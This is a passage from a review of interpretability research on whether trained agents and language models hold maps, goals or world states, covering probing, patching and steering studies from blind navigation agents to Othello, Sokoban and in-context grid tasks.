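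When there is one goal and no other rewards, a probe for distance to the goal can't show whether a network represents distance or value, because the best attainable value depends only on path distance. Adding a second prize worth half as much would help distinguish the two, because a cell closer to a prize could then have a lower value. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cell five steps from the large prize is worth 0.59, while a cell three steps from the small prize and at least ten from the large one is worth 0.36.

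In some tasks, probing can't distinguish a general model of the environment from the information needed to choose an action. Li and colleagues give the example of Othello, where the legal moves reveal most of the board. Finding the board in the activations of a network trained to make legal moves therefore doesn't show whether it learned a general model of the game or only what it needs to pick a move. They recommend tasks in which the levels of state abstraction differ. They also test how well a probe can answer questions about a particular object from the object's name alone, by comparing a probe that receives the activation and a code for the name with one that receives only the name.

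### Comparing distances between activations

Researchers can also test for a metric map without training a probe. They measure how far apart the activations are for every pair of positions and compare these distances with the distances in the maze. In the earlier grid, the start S and the goal G are on opposite sides of a wall, and F is nine cells beyond G. Suppose the activations for S and G are 5.0 apart, those for G and F 5.2, and those for S and F 9.6. These activation distances have a correlation of 0.62 with straight-line distance, almost 1 with path distance, and almost −1 with the difference in value.

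Three pairs are too few to support a conclusion, and in this case path distance and value difference are exact opposites. A 15×15 grid without walls has 25,200 pairs of cells, but straight-line and path distances rise together in it, so the test needs walls that force detours. Because the pairs share cells, they aren't independent, so researchers should estimate chance by shuffling which activation belongs to which position.

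Representational similarity analysis compares two systems, such as a network and a brain, by the pattern of distances between representations within each system, rather than by matching individual units.

Kutluozen and colleagues measure how much of the variance in a network's activations a variable accounts for, which they call reverse predictivity. In their simulation with points in a square, at a width of 1,024 units, a linear decoder recovered position almost perfectly from every network. But position accounted for only about 20% of the variance in the untrained network, compared with 78% in a trained one and 99% when training also penalised large weights. Both trained networks had the same task, so a map can dominate a network's geometry partly because of the weight penalty.

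### From decoding to use

Even if training put a variable into the activations, the network may not rely on it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) shows this in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The networks learned to close nested brackets, which requires finding the latest bracket that is still open. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the directions the depth probe had found did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link that carries information to each closing bracket from its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random link.

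Further interventions suggested that the networks do use the decoded directions to help determine where attention should go. The networks have only two layers, and their task depends on finding a single matching symbol, so larger networks may behave differently. Tests on a language model in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also suggest that many features a probe relies on have little effect on the model's answers.

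Activation patching tests more directly whether a network uses the information it represents. Researchers build two mazes that differ only in the goal's position, so that the best first move is east in the first and south in the second. They run the agent on both and save the activations. Then they rerun it on the first maze, replacing the activations at a chosen layer and position with those from the second. If the agent now goes south, those activations carry enough information to redirect it. Sharma and colleagues used patching to find where their networks retrieve the matching bracket. Patching before the second layer's attention step restored almost no correct answers, while patching just after it restored them all.

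Good patching experiments use only pairs of mazes in which the agent already chooses correctly. They also include pairs with the same best move, to check that replacing activations doesn't itself disrupt the agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* takes both precautions. A negative result is harder to interpret, because a network may keep copies of the information at several layers. In that study, patching changed the model's action only when it covered every layer at once. But replacing every layer at the positions that describe the maze is nearly the same as replacing the maze itself, so researchers can learn little from it about where the network keeps the goal.

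Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations instead of copying them from another run. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum. The model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, then claimed to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model actively uses the feature. The experiment shows that the feature can affect the output, but such a large increase can't show how much the feature contributes to an ordinary answer.

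Steering can also work where decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports ten cases in which adding a vector changed a language model's behaviour although simple decoders couldn't recover the answer. A small nonlinear decoder could recover it in five of them. For a navigating agent, a useful steering test would add the difference between its activations when the goal is in the north and when it is in the south. The agent should turn round, but a probe for walls should still find them in the same places.

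### Why variance is a poor measure of importance

The share of variance that a feature explains in a network's representations can be a misleading measure of how much the feature matters. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to report two unrelated features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. Both mattered equally to the task, and the network learned both perfectly. Yet just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

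Learning order explains part of this gap, because networks tend to learn simple features first and early features take up more variance. When the team trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. A network can also build a complicated feature from several intermediate patterns, which spreads the variance out. When the team trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

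Frequency has a similar effect. Features present in 10% of the examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. However, the biases don't always favour easier features. In some image networks, shape took up more variance than colour, although the networks learned colour first.

These biases affect several common methods. Researchers often simplify activations by keeping only the few directions with the most variance. With two such directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it stayed at chance on the hard one until at least four were kept. In representational similarity analysis, two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Features with low variance can still influence the network's answers. Steering flipped the answer for either feature without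 affecting the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller change to the activations.

A goal that appears in every maze may therefore account for much of the variance because it appeared often in training and the network learned it early. A hazard that appears in one maze in ten may account for little, even if the agent always avoids it. For the same reason, the rats' larger positional signal doesn't show that position mattered more to them than the goal, although it is unclear whether brains have the same biases. Researchers could run a fairer test by training several networks on identical mazes with the same object and making the object useful to only some of them. Any consistent difference in variance would then come from the object's usefulness, perhaps because networks learned the object earlier when it was useful.

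Patching and steering don't fully solve the problem, because researchers usually use tools that favour high-variance features to choose what to change. Lampinen and colleagues add in their 2025 article that a strong intervention on one feature can hide the contribution of another. They recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, so that researchers notice when the features they have found don't account for it. If researchers remove every stove-related direction they can find and an agent still avoids a hot stove, they have missed something the agent uses.

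## What do agents trained to navigate keep in memory?

A navigating agent with a camera can look at its surroundings instead of remembering them, which makes it hard to tell what its memory contributes. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to cross houses, then examined what the agents' memories contained. Their results are the best-known evidence that a map can arise from learning to navigate, although a simpler explanation also fits some of them.

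### Crossing a house blind

The houses are virtual copies of real buildings. At the start of each episode, the agent receives the goal's coordinates relative to its starting point, such as five metres north and two metres west. It can move forward 25 cm, turn 10° left or right, or stop, and it must stop within 20 cm of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. Its only sensor gives its current position and heading relative to the start. The agent therefore always has its own coordinates and the goal's, but it gets no information about a wall until it walks into one.

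Each agent uses an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, which carries some of its activations from one step to the next. The agent's memory consists of these 3,072 numbers and starts empty in each episode. Nothing in the network's design is laid out like a map. The agents trained for about two billion steps in 483 buildings, with a reward for progress towards the goal and a bonus for reaching it. The team measured progress along the shortest walkable path, so the reward carried information about the geometry of the training buildings, but the agents received no reward during testing.

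In 18 new buildings, the blind agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. A sighted agent with a depth camera, which other researchers had trained on a larger set of buildings, reached it in 94.0%. The blind agents took longer routes, though. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, with a score of zero for a failed episode. It averaged 62.9% for the blind agents and 83.0% for the sighted agent. A hand-written rule that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall in the way scored 46.0%, even when the team specified which way to turn at each wall.

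The blind agents' success depended on memory. When the team limited their memory to the latest observation, the agents almost never reached the goal. Performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of walking.

The memory also recorded collisions. The agent has no touch sensor, but it has probably hit something if it tries to move forward and its position barely changes. A linear probe on the memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and a probe restricted to ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers still reached 96%. Wijmans and colleagues compared these results with random guessing, at 50%, but not with an untrained network. An untrained network might also pass on some of this information from the agent's inputs, though it would be more surprising if ten of its units carried nearly all of it.

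### Giving one agent's memory to another

To test whether the memory helped with navigation, the team adapted a 1973 experiment with chimpanzees. An experimenter carried a chimpanzee around while hiding food, and the animal later collected the food by shortcuts instead of retracing the experimenter's route. In the team's version, one blind agent travels from a start S to a target T. A second blind agent then starts at S with the first agent's final memory and also travels to T. The team trained the second agent separately to use such memories and tested it in buildings that were new to both agents.

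The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. Memory accounts for only part of this 22-point gap. A second agent that started with an empty memory scored about 72%, still well above the first agent. One reason is that the second agent's scores leave out the roughly 5% of episodes in which the first agent failed. Leaving those episodes out of the first agent's score as well would raise it to about 66%. A fairer estimate of the memory's benefit is the 13-point difference between second agents with and without it, which is still large.

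The team also moved an untrained network along the first agent's path and transplanted the resulting memory. That memory worked no better than an empty one, so the first agent had learned to store its experience in a usable form.

The memory was equally useful for the return trip from T to S, which is evidence that it was not a simple list of moves. The second agent also crossed places the first had never visited. In episodes where the first agent's path was less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first's, or 0.55 metres on the return trip. Wijmans and colleagues infer that the memory includes guesses about unvisited space, such as that an agent can cut diagonally across a room. But 0.32 metres is little more than one forward step, so most of these shortcuts must have been small.

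Much of the improvement came from skipping detours. A memory of the route without its dead ends would explain most of these results, since an agent could follow that route in either direction and smooth its corners. Both tests used the original endpoints, so they can't show whether the memory would help an agent reach a third place. That would be a better test of a map, because a map should be useful for goals the first agent never had.

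### Drawing a floor plan from memory

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan of open and blocked space from the agent's final memory. The decoder only had to cover places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by overlap, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area covered by either. The average overlap was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for the untrained network.

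The comparison shows that training made the memory more informative about the building, but not that the memory holds a floor plan. The decoder was a large nonlinear network that had learned what houses usually look like. If the agent had walked beside one wall, the decoder often drew another parallel to it, as in a corridor. The team accepts that such predictions require knowledge of typical buildings as well as the agent's memory. The decoder could also infer part of the floor plan from a record of the agent's path, because every place the agent has walked through must be open.

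In a further test, a second agent received the transplanted memory but no position readings. It could often complete trips of up to five metres. The memory therefore held at least some metric information, enough about distance and direction to guide short walks.

### Why detours disappear

The blind agents often went the wrong way. The team marked detours by hand in 216 episodes, counting any stretch of path that roughly formed a loop. About 62% of the episodes had at least one, and the average detour lasted 101 steps and covered just over eight metres.

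Wijmans and colleagues then used decoders to predict the agent's earlier positions from its current memory. The predictions were generally accurate. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was one metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder given a memory from an unrelated trip. Predictions were less accurate for positions inside detours. The researchers conclude that the agent forgets detours and keeps what is relevant to reaching its goal, so the map depends on the task.

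They also describe the agent as memory-limited, which could explain why it forgets, but not why it forgets detours first. It may do so because a dead end matters little once the agent has found the way past it. The two explanations are compatible, but the experiment doesn't establish either, since it varied neither the size of the memory nor the usefulness of the detour.

Part of the effect might also come from the measurement. Even if all memories faded equally, a decoder would tend to guess positions along a smooth path and make its largest errors in loops. The team also divided each error by the distance between the agent's current and earlier positions, so an error of one metre counts as 0.1 if the earlier position is ten metres away and 0.5 if it is two metres away. This can make memories of loops look worse than they are, because a loop brings the agent back near where it was. Similarly,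 when the team predicted the agent's future positions, backtracking made the predictions look worse than chance by relative error, although they were no worse in metres.

Some evidence of forgetting doesn't rely on this ratio. A separate decoder that drew all the places the agent had visited was less confident about a detour than about the rest of the path, at least in the example the team gives. The second agents' habit of skipping detours also fits with forgetting, although an agent might skip a detour because it remembers that the detour leads nowhere.

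A better experiment would train two groups of agents on the same buildings and require only one group to return to a dead end later, perhaps to collect something. If that group remembered its dead ends better, relevance to the task would be the cause. Repeating the experiment with larger memories would show how much this selection depends on limited memory.

### Agents that can see

The evidence for a map is much weaker in agents with a depth camera. Floor plans decoded from a trained sighted agent scored slightly lower on overlap than those from an untrained one (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on a measure that gives open and blocked space equal weight (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues call the results mixed. They couldn't use the memory transplant to settle the question because sighted agents already take nearly the shortest path, so a second agent given the first one's memory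 has little room to improve.

Agents with cameras may not need to store a detailed floor plan, since they can look again, as Brooks's argument would suggest. They might still remember something sparser, such as which rooms connect, and fill in the rest from the camera. So the finding in blind agents may not apply to robots with cameras, which are more common.

### Do metric codes come from navigation or from the modeller?

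Researchers had already been debating the more specific claim that networks trained on navigation develop units like the brain's grid cells. Much of this work trains networks on path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. According to Wijmans and colleagues, Banino and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained this way formed grid-like codes, which helped an artificial agent navigate. This could be taken to mean that the hexagonal firing patterns of grid cells are a natural solution for anything that has to find its way.

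Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, dispute the claim that networks generally develop grid-like units when they learn path integration. They trained networks under a wide range of settings and found that the networks almost always learned path integration but almost never developed grid-like units. The exceptions occurred when the modeller carefully chose the outputs the network had to match during training, and even then the units lacked key properties of biological grid cells. In a follow-up, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

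This is good evidence that path integration alone doesn't usually produce grid-like units, but not evidence against metric codes in general. A network that tracks its position accurately has to encode it somehow, and a hexagonal pattern is only one way to do that.

The modeller's choices also matter for simpler position codes. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built ForageWorld, a 96×96 grid where an agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. The agent sees only a 9×11 window around itself. Food runs out where the agent has been eating, so the agent has to leave and come back later, and the layout changes every episode. The reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half their maximum. The agent uses a recurrent network with 512 memory units and has no built-in map.

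Trained agents explored in widening loops, then returned to food patches by fairly direct routes. Researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 decisions by five agents to predict from each patch's history whether the agent would return to it. The agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen many cows, their food. They avoided patches where they had met predators, but this effect was much weaker. Nearness to water made no detectable difference.

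An agent can't see most patches when it sets out, so these choices suggest that it remembers what it found in a place as well as where the place is. However, the model didn't include the distance to each patch, and agents may favour recently visited patches partly because they are close. The team inferred these preferences from behaviour and didn't decode predators or food from the activations, so the study can't show how the network represents them.

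A linear decoder could estimate the agent's position up to 50–100 steps in the past or future, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues take as a sign of memory and planning. However, decoding future positions may not require the agent to plan. An agent far to the east of its starting point has probably come from the west and will probably go back that way, so its current position alone would give some information about both its past and future positions.

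The position code also depended on an extra training objective. Besides learning to survive, the agents had to output their position relative to where they started the episode. In agents trained without this objective, a linear decoder did no better than chance at recovering position. These agents still moved in much the same way, but they performed worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. The reward for survival therefore didn't produce a linearly decodable position code, even though a position code was useful in large arenas. The agents may still have encoded position in some other form.

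The blind agents had similar help, since they received their coordinates as input at every step, while ForageWorld agents had to learn to predict theirs. The blind agents learned to remember earlier positions and collisions, which is different from learning to work out where they were.

### How seeking reward can spoil a map

An agent that always heads for the reward sees less of its environment, so it has less to learn a map from. The earlier comparison of mice with different habits couldn't isolate this effect, because the mice might have differed in other ways. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* also reports a controlled experiment with artificial agents.

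The agents moved through a branching maze of 127 locations, with water at the end of one branch. Each agent trained a network to predict its next location and the chance of finding water there. While exploring, the agent chose the actions from which it expected to learn most. At every exploratory step, it switched with probability p to seeking reward and followed its current estimates of value until it reached the water. It then had to explore again for seven steps. The network and its training objective were the same for every p, so any difference between agents had to come from the paths they took.

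Agents that only explored learned the maze's connections best, and predictions got worse as p rose. Exploring agents also had better-organised internal codes than reward-driven ones on three measures, averaged over 30 runs: whether the codes for successive locations on a path followed the order of depth in the maze, whether moves inwards and outwards had separate codes, and whether a path through the maze gave a smooth path through the activations. Smoothness was measured as the length of the path in activation space divided by the straight-line distance between its ends, so a perfectly straight path scores 1.

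In this experiment, a strong focus on the goal damaged both the agents' map of the maze and their information about the goal. Agents reached the water fastest when p was only about 0.025 to 0.05. When p was much higher, they often failed to predict reward at the water's location, because they acted on poor estimates and saw too little of the maze to correct them. The maze was small and had no loops, and the agent received the identity of its location at each step, so it is unclear how large the effect would be in a richer environment.

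### Two learning methods, two codes

Agents can solve the same maze equally well and still represent it differently. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) compared two standard training methods in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns the value of each action and picks the highest-valued one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts action probabilities directly and learns values only to aid training. Both methods used the same network design, except for the final output layers, and had the same task of reaching a goal in a picture of a branching maze.

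They then asked which positions the networks treated as similar. One possibility is to group positions with the same best action, as in the coarsest code for the kitchen robot. Another is to group positions that are equivalent by symmetry. Let g be a transformation, such as a reflection, that maps each state s to gs and each action a to ga. It is a symmetry of the task if, for all states and actions,

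T(gs′ | gs, ga) = T(s′ | s, a) and R(gs, ga) = R(s, a).

The kitchen without a penalty has such a symmetry. If we reflect it across the diagonal through the goal and swap west with south and east with north, the task stays the same. The cell east of the goal and the cell north of it become equivalent, although the best action is west in one and south in the other. Merging mirror images reduces the 25 cells to 15 classes. The code for rewards and transitions couldn't merge any of these cells, because it didn't allow for renaming the actions.

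In the maze, DQN gave similar activations to symmetric positions but not to positions that merely shared a best action. PPO did the reverse. About 30% of all pairs of positions shared a best action, and only 5% of those were also symmetric, so the two groupings overlap too little to explain PPO's result.

DQN and PPO also differ in their training data, since DQN reuses old experience while PPO learns from what its current policy has just done. To separate the effect of the data from that of the learning objective, the team trained a third method, SARSA, which learns values as DQN does but from current experience as PPO does. In a smaller version of the maze, SARSA's internal representation resembled DQN's, so the difference between DQN and PPO seems to come from the learning objective. The same pattern appeared in a pole-balancing task and in the video game Pong, but the signal for symmetry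 was weaker, especially in Pong.

Neither code is a metric map, because symmetric positions can be some distance apart, in different branches of the maze, and positions that share a best action can be almost anywhere. Halvagal and colleagues note that the symmetric groups in this maze coincide with groups of equal value, so DQN may have learned little about the maze's structure beyond the value of each position. They measured overall similarity, which mostly reflects features with high variance, so either network could also have a weaker code for exact position that this measure missed.

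The difference might matter when the task changes. The team trained agents on one of three Atari games (Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong) and then moved them to another. Early in the second game, DQN agents generally benefited from their training on the first, while PPO agents mostly gained nothing or did worse. DQN's clearest failure came in the move from Space Invaders to Pong, which have different axes of symmetry. This fits the idea that DQN carries symmetries from one game to the next, but the team acknowledges that the result is a correlation. There were only three runs per condition, and the two methods differ in other ways that could affect transfer.

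A task doesn't fully determine how a network represents it. Two networks can both meet the minimum set by the theory of state abstraction but organise the rest of their representations around different things, depending on how they learned.

### A plan laid out on a grid

The clearest example of an agent representing layout and goal relevance together comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays on an 8×8 board with four boxes. The agent has no explicit world model and was trained only with rewards for playing well.

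The agent's network has three recurrent layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates each square's numbers based on the board and the numbers for neighbouring squares. It does this three times before each move, so information can spread across the board.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might plan by marking each square with what it was going to do there. They trained linear probes to read two such marks, the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each mark can be up, down, left, right or never. The labels depend on the agent's later moves, so the team could assign them only after the episode ended.

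The probes predicted both marks far better than similar probes given the board itself. They did about as well with the network's numbers for a single square as with those for the 3×3 block around it, whereas the probes given the board improved considerably with the larger block. The network had evidently gathered the relevant information from elsewhere and stored it at the square it concerned. A single-square probe has only 160 adjustable weights, so it is unlikely to have worked out the plan by itself.

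When the team drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes one was missing. The paths changed as the network computed. In some examples they grew forwards from a box, in others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In one case the network began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. These plans appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to play better when given extra time to compute.

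These examples alone show only that the agent's future moves can be read in advance. The team therefore also changed the activations that represent the plan, and found that they could make the agent form and carry out a different one. This makes the Sokoban result stronger than the position decoding in ForageWorld, where nobody tested whether changing the decoded information would change the agent's behavior.

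The code is spatial because each square has its own place in the network, and it is task-relevant because the network stores the square's role in the agent's plan there. The designers built the grid layout into the network, but the agent learned to store plans in it. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent without a built-in layout would develop one. The blind agents' unstructured memory is better evidence on that question.

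The two decoded marks also show only which squares the agent intends to use, not why it rejects the others. A square gets the label "never" whether the agent ignores it because it is out of the way or avoids it because pushing a box from it would ruin the puzzle. The agent abandons routes that won't work, so its network must register some of these problems, but the marks don't identify them.

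## Do language models keep the state of a world or only what a task needs?

The blind agents and the Sokoban agent each learned a single kind of task, and their memories unsurprisingly reflect it. A language model learns to predict the next word in text about almost anything, which might favour a more general record of the world the text describes. Early probing studies seemed to find such records, but later work found that this evidence was weaker than it looked and that a model can encode a map well yet make little use of it.

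### Boards and coordinates read from activations

In 2023 Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and others trained small transformers to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games, in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip each other's. Although the networks received only lists of moves, the board position could be decoded from their activations with probes. This suggested that a network can build a model of a world from sequences alone.

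*Do LLMs Build World Representations?* objects that the legal moves reveal most of the board. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs against another disc of the player's own colour, so each legal move gives information about several squares. The objection is slightly too strong, because a list of legal moves gives only one yes-or-no answer per square, while a square can be black, white or empty, so many different boards share the same list. Still, the task could account for much of what the probes found.

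The other well-known result concerns real geography. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama-2, a language model from Meta, the names of places around the world and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The probes reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Gurnee and Tegmark described what they found as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

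Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word embeddings instead of a language model. These embeddings give each word a fixed list of 300 numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. A probe applied to the average of the lists for the words in a place's name reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on the same data. It can do this well because texts about neighbouring places share vocabulary about language, culture and weather.

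Llama-2 still did much better, but Barenholtz found that its advantage came mostly from putting places in the right country. Within a country, every representation he tested ordered places poorly. Some of the advantage also came from identifying which place a name refers to. Static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which don't confuse places with the same name, matched a smaller language model, Pythia-2.8B. Llama-2's activations therefore contain a coarse map at best, and a probe could recover a good part of that map from word statistics. Barenholtz didn't test whether the model uses the map.

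### Moving objects between containers

Li and colleagues built a task called REPLACE, in which a general record of the world differs from what the agent needs. A text describes a row of containers, the objects in each, the agent's position and a desired arrangement. The language model must write a series of actions that produces this arrangement. The agent can move to the next container on the left or right, pick up an object from the container beside it, or put down an object it holds. Solutions take two to six actions. A second version uses rooms in a 2×3 grid.

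In one example, the agent stands at a basket containing a creature and a letter, and its goal is to hold the letter. To choose the best action, it needs to know only that the letter is in that basket. A full description of the state would also include the car, the coat and the crown in the other containers.

The team worked out which facts each level of state abstraction requires, then trained a separate two-layer neural probe for each kind of fact. Each probe's input was the activations at the last position in the text, from which the model produces its next word. For questions about a particular object, the input also included a code for the object's name.

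Some facts are easier to guess than others, so the team converted each probe's score x into a recovery rate, (x − β)/(1 − β), where β is the score from guessing each answer at random as often as it occurs. Negative rates count as zero. For example, if a probe scores 0.8 and random guessing scores 0.2, the recovery rate is 75%.

With only two worked examples in the prompt, Llama2-13b solved 3.07% of the problems and Mistral-7b, another open model, solved 2.12%. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised these figures to 88.30% and 92.15%. The following results for Llama2-13b are averages of the recovery rates that Li and colleagues report for each fact.

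| Level | Facts it requires | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw state | Container names, current and desired place of every object, agent's position | 15.2% | 28.2% |
| Rewards and transitions | The same without container names | 14.0% | 30.3% |
| Optimal action values | Agent's position, objects it holds, contents of the container beside it, containers still to visit, next object to handle | 20.9% | 71.2% |
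| Best action | Next object to handle and its direction | 14.5% | 85.7% |

The first two levels also seem to improve, but only because they include the agent's position, whose recovery rate rose from 16.8% to 97.5%. Without it, the average for the raw state barely changes, from 14.9% to 14.4%. After fine-tuning, the probes recovered the contents of the container beside the agent 90.9% of the time, but the current contents of containers in general only 7.8% of the time. In both cases, a container counted as wrong if the probe misplaced a single object.

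The high recovery rate for the best action is almost guaranteed, because the last activations determine what the model writes next. The rise from zero to 58.7% for the containers still to visit is more informative, since this information goes beyond the next move. However, the rate for held objects stayed at about 30%, although the agent needs this information to avoid illegal moves. The model therefore didn't encode everything that the level for action values requires, at least not in the probed activations.

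Li and colleagues conclude that the model discards most of the general state, but another of their tests suggests that the layout remains in the network and the last position collects only the part relevant to the next action. When they probed the activations at the words naming each object, they recovered the objects' locations 95.7% of the time. The model can also use those earlier words when it processes later ones. However, because it processes text from left to right, its activations for the opening description can't reflect later moves and may mostly encode where the objects started.

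In the original task, an object's colour is irrelevant, and the probes recovered nothing about it. In follow-up experiments, the team added a paint action and made colour part of the goal. The recovery rate rose to 37.7% for whether a nearby object lacked a given colour, but only to 1.9% for the colours themselves. The last activations therefore represented a comparison useful for choosing an action more clearly than they represented the object's colour.

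The other experiment mixed random legal moves into the training solutions to test whether more exploration would produce a more general representation, but it didn't. For Llama3-8b, the average fell from 30.6% to 27.4% for rewards and transitions, and from 87.8% to 72.1% for the best action. None of these experiments changed the activations, so they can't show which of the decoded facts the model used.

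### Good directions from an incoherent map

A network can track its position well and still lack a consistent map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned Manhattan taxi trips into sequences of an origin, a destination and compass directions. They trained transformers from scratch to predict the next direction. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

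All three networks gave valid routes on 96% to 99% of new trips. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from each network's activations with at least 91% accuracy, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

Tests such as checking for legal moves had made the Othello networks look as if they had learned the game. The team shows why this test is too easy. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

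They therefore looked at longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If a continuation is legal in one situation but not in another, the network should allow it only in the first. The team also forced detours by replacing some of the network's chosen turns with random legal ones, always leaving a route to the destination.

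| Training routes | Intersection decoded | Equivalent situations treated alike | Distinguishing continuations found | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, varied street lengths | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Replacing just 1% of turns cut the first network's valid routes from 99% to 69%. The test of distinguishing continuations is somewhat unfair to this network because its training didn't encourage legal turns that weren't on a shortest route. The test with equivalent situations is fairer because the shortest way onward doesn't depend on how the driver arrived, but the network passed it only 10% of the time.

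Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each network's routes. Even the map from the random-walk network had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real one. Yet this network handled detours well, so an incoherent map doesn't always make an agent fail. Its share of valid routes fell to 93% when the team replaced half its turns with the legal turns it gave the lowest probability, and to 51% when they replaced three quarters.

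The theory of state abstraction may explain why training on shortest routes left the networks so fragile. A network that only continues efficient routes doesn't need to represent what to do after a wrong turn. Data and size may also have contributed, since the random-walk network had more data than the other two and was much larger than the network trained on exact shortest routes. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained with varied street lengths was as large as the random-walk network and failed as badly as the smaller one.

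The team found the same pattern when it retested two Othello networks from the original research. The two had scored about equally on earlier tests. The network trained on synthetic games did well on the new measures and played almost perfectly after forced detours, while the one trained on championship games did badly on the measures and failed as soon as it was forced into a detour. So a network may not be able to continue from an unusual position even if the board can be read from its activations.

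These results seem to conflict with those from REPLACE, where random moves didn't produce a more general representation, but the two studies used different methods. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an existing language model on solutions with some random moves added, and examined only its activations at the last position. Vafa and colleagues trained their random-walk network from scratch on 91 million walks and tested its behavior.

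### Maps that models build but barely use

The taxi networks learned one city during training, but a language-model agent in an unfamiliar place has to work out the layout from its prompt. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this with imaginary grids whose cells were labelled with unrelated words. The prompt listed the words along a random walk through the grid. In four open models with up to 27 billion weights, they confirmed an earlier finding that a model's activations come to reflect the layout as the walk gets longer. The activations for two words became more similar if their cells were close together, as one would expect of a metric map.

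When the models had to continue the walk immediately, they reliably named a neighbouring cell. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply, although their activations reflected the grid at least as well. In a harder test, the models saw examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two cells below it, and had to apply it to a new word. The best results were about 40%, on the smaller 4×4 grid. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75% on that grid. They could evidently learn the rule from examples but had trouble using the map they had inferred, a kind of representation that Lepori and colleagues call "inert".

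They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. These models did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that models use the map better when the prompt includes several solved problems before the question, each with its own random walk and arrangement of words. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families, and the demonstrations helped even when they used a grid of a different shape.

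The map itself hadn't improved, since a linear probe identified neighbouring cells about equally well with and without demonstrations. To test whether the models used this information more, the team removed the directions the probe had found and compared the effect with removing the same number of random directions. The extra damage to the models' answers from removing the probe's directions was greater when the prompt included demonstrations. This is causal evidence that demonstrations made the models rely on the map more, although Matsutani and colleagues describe this reliance as still partial. They also note that some of the improvement came from shortcuts, such as ruling out candidate answers.

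The demonstrations also changed where the map was in the activations. Probes trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them, although a newly trained probe worked in either case. Someone monitoring an agent with a fixed probe could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent had lost its map when only the prompt had changed.

### How little of the past an agent has to keep

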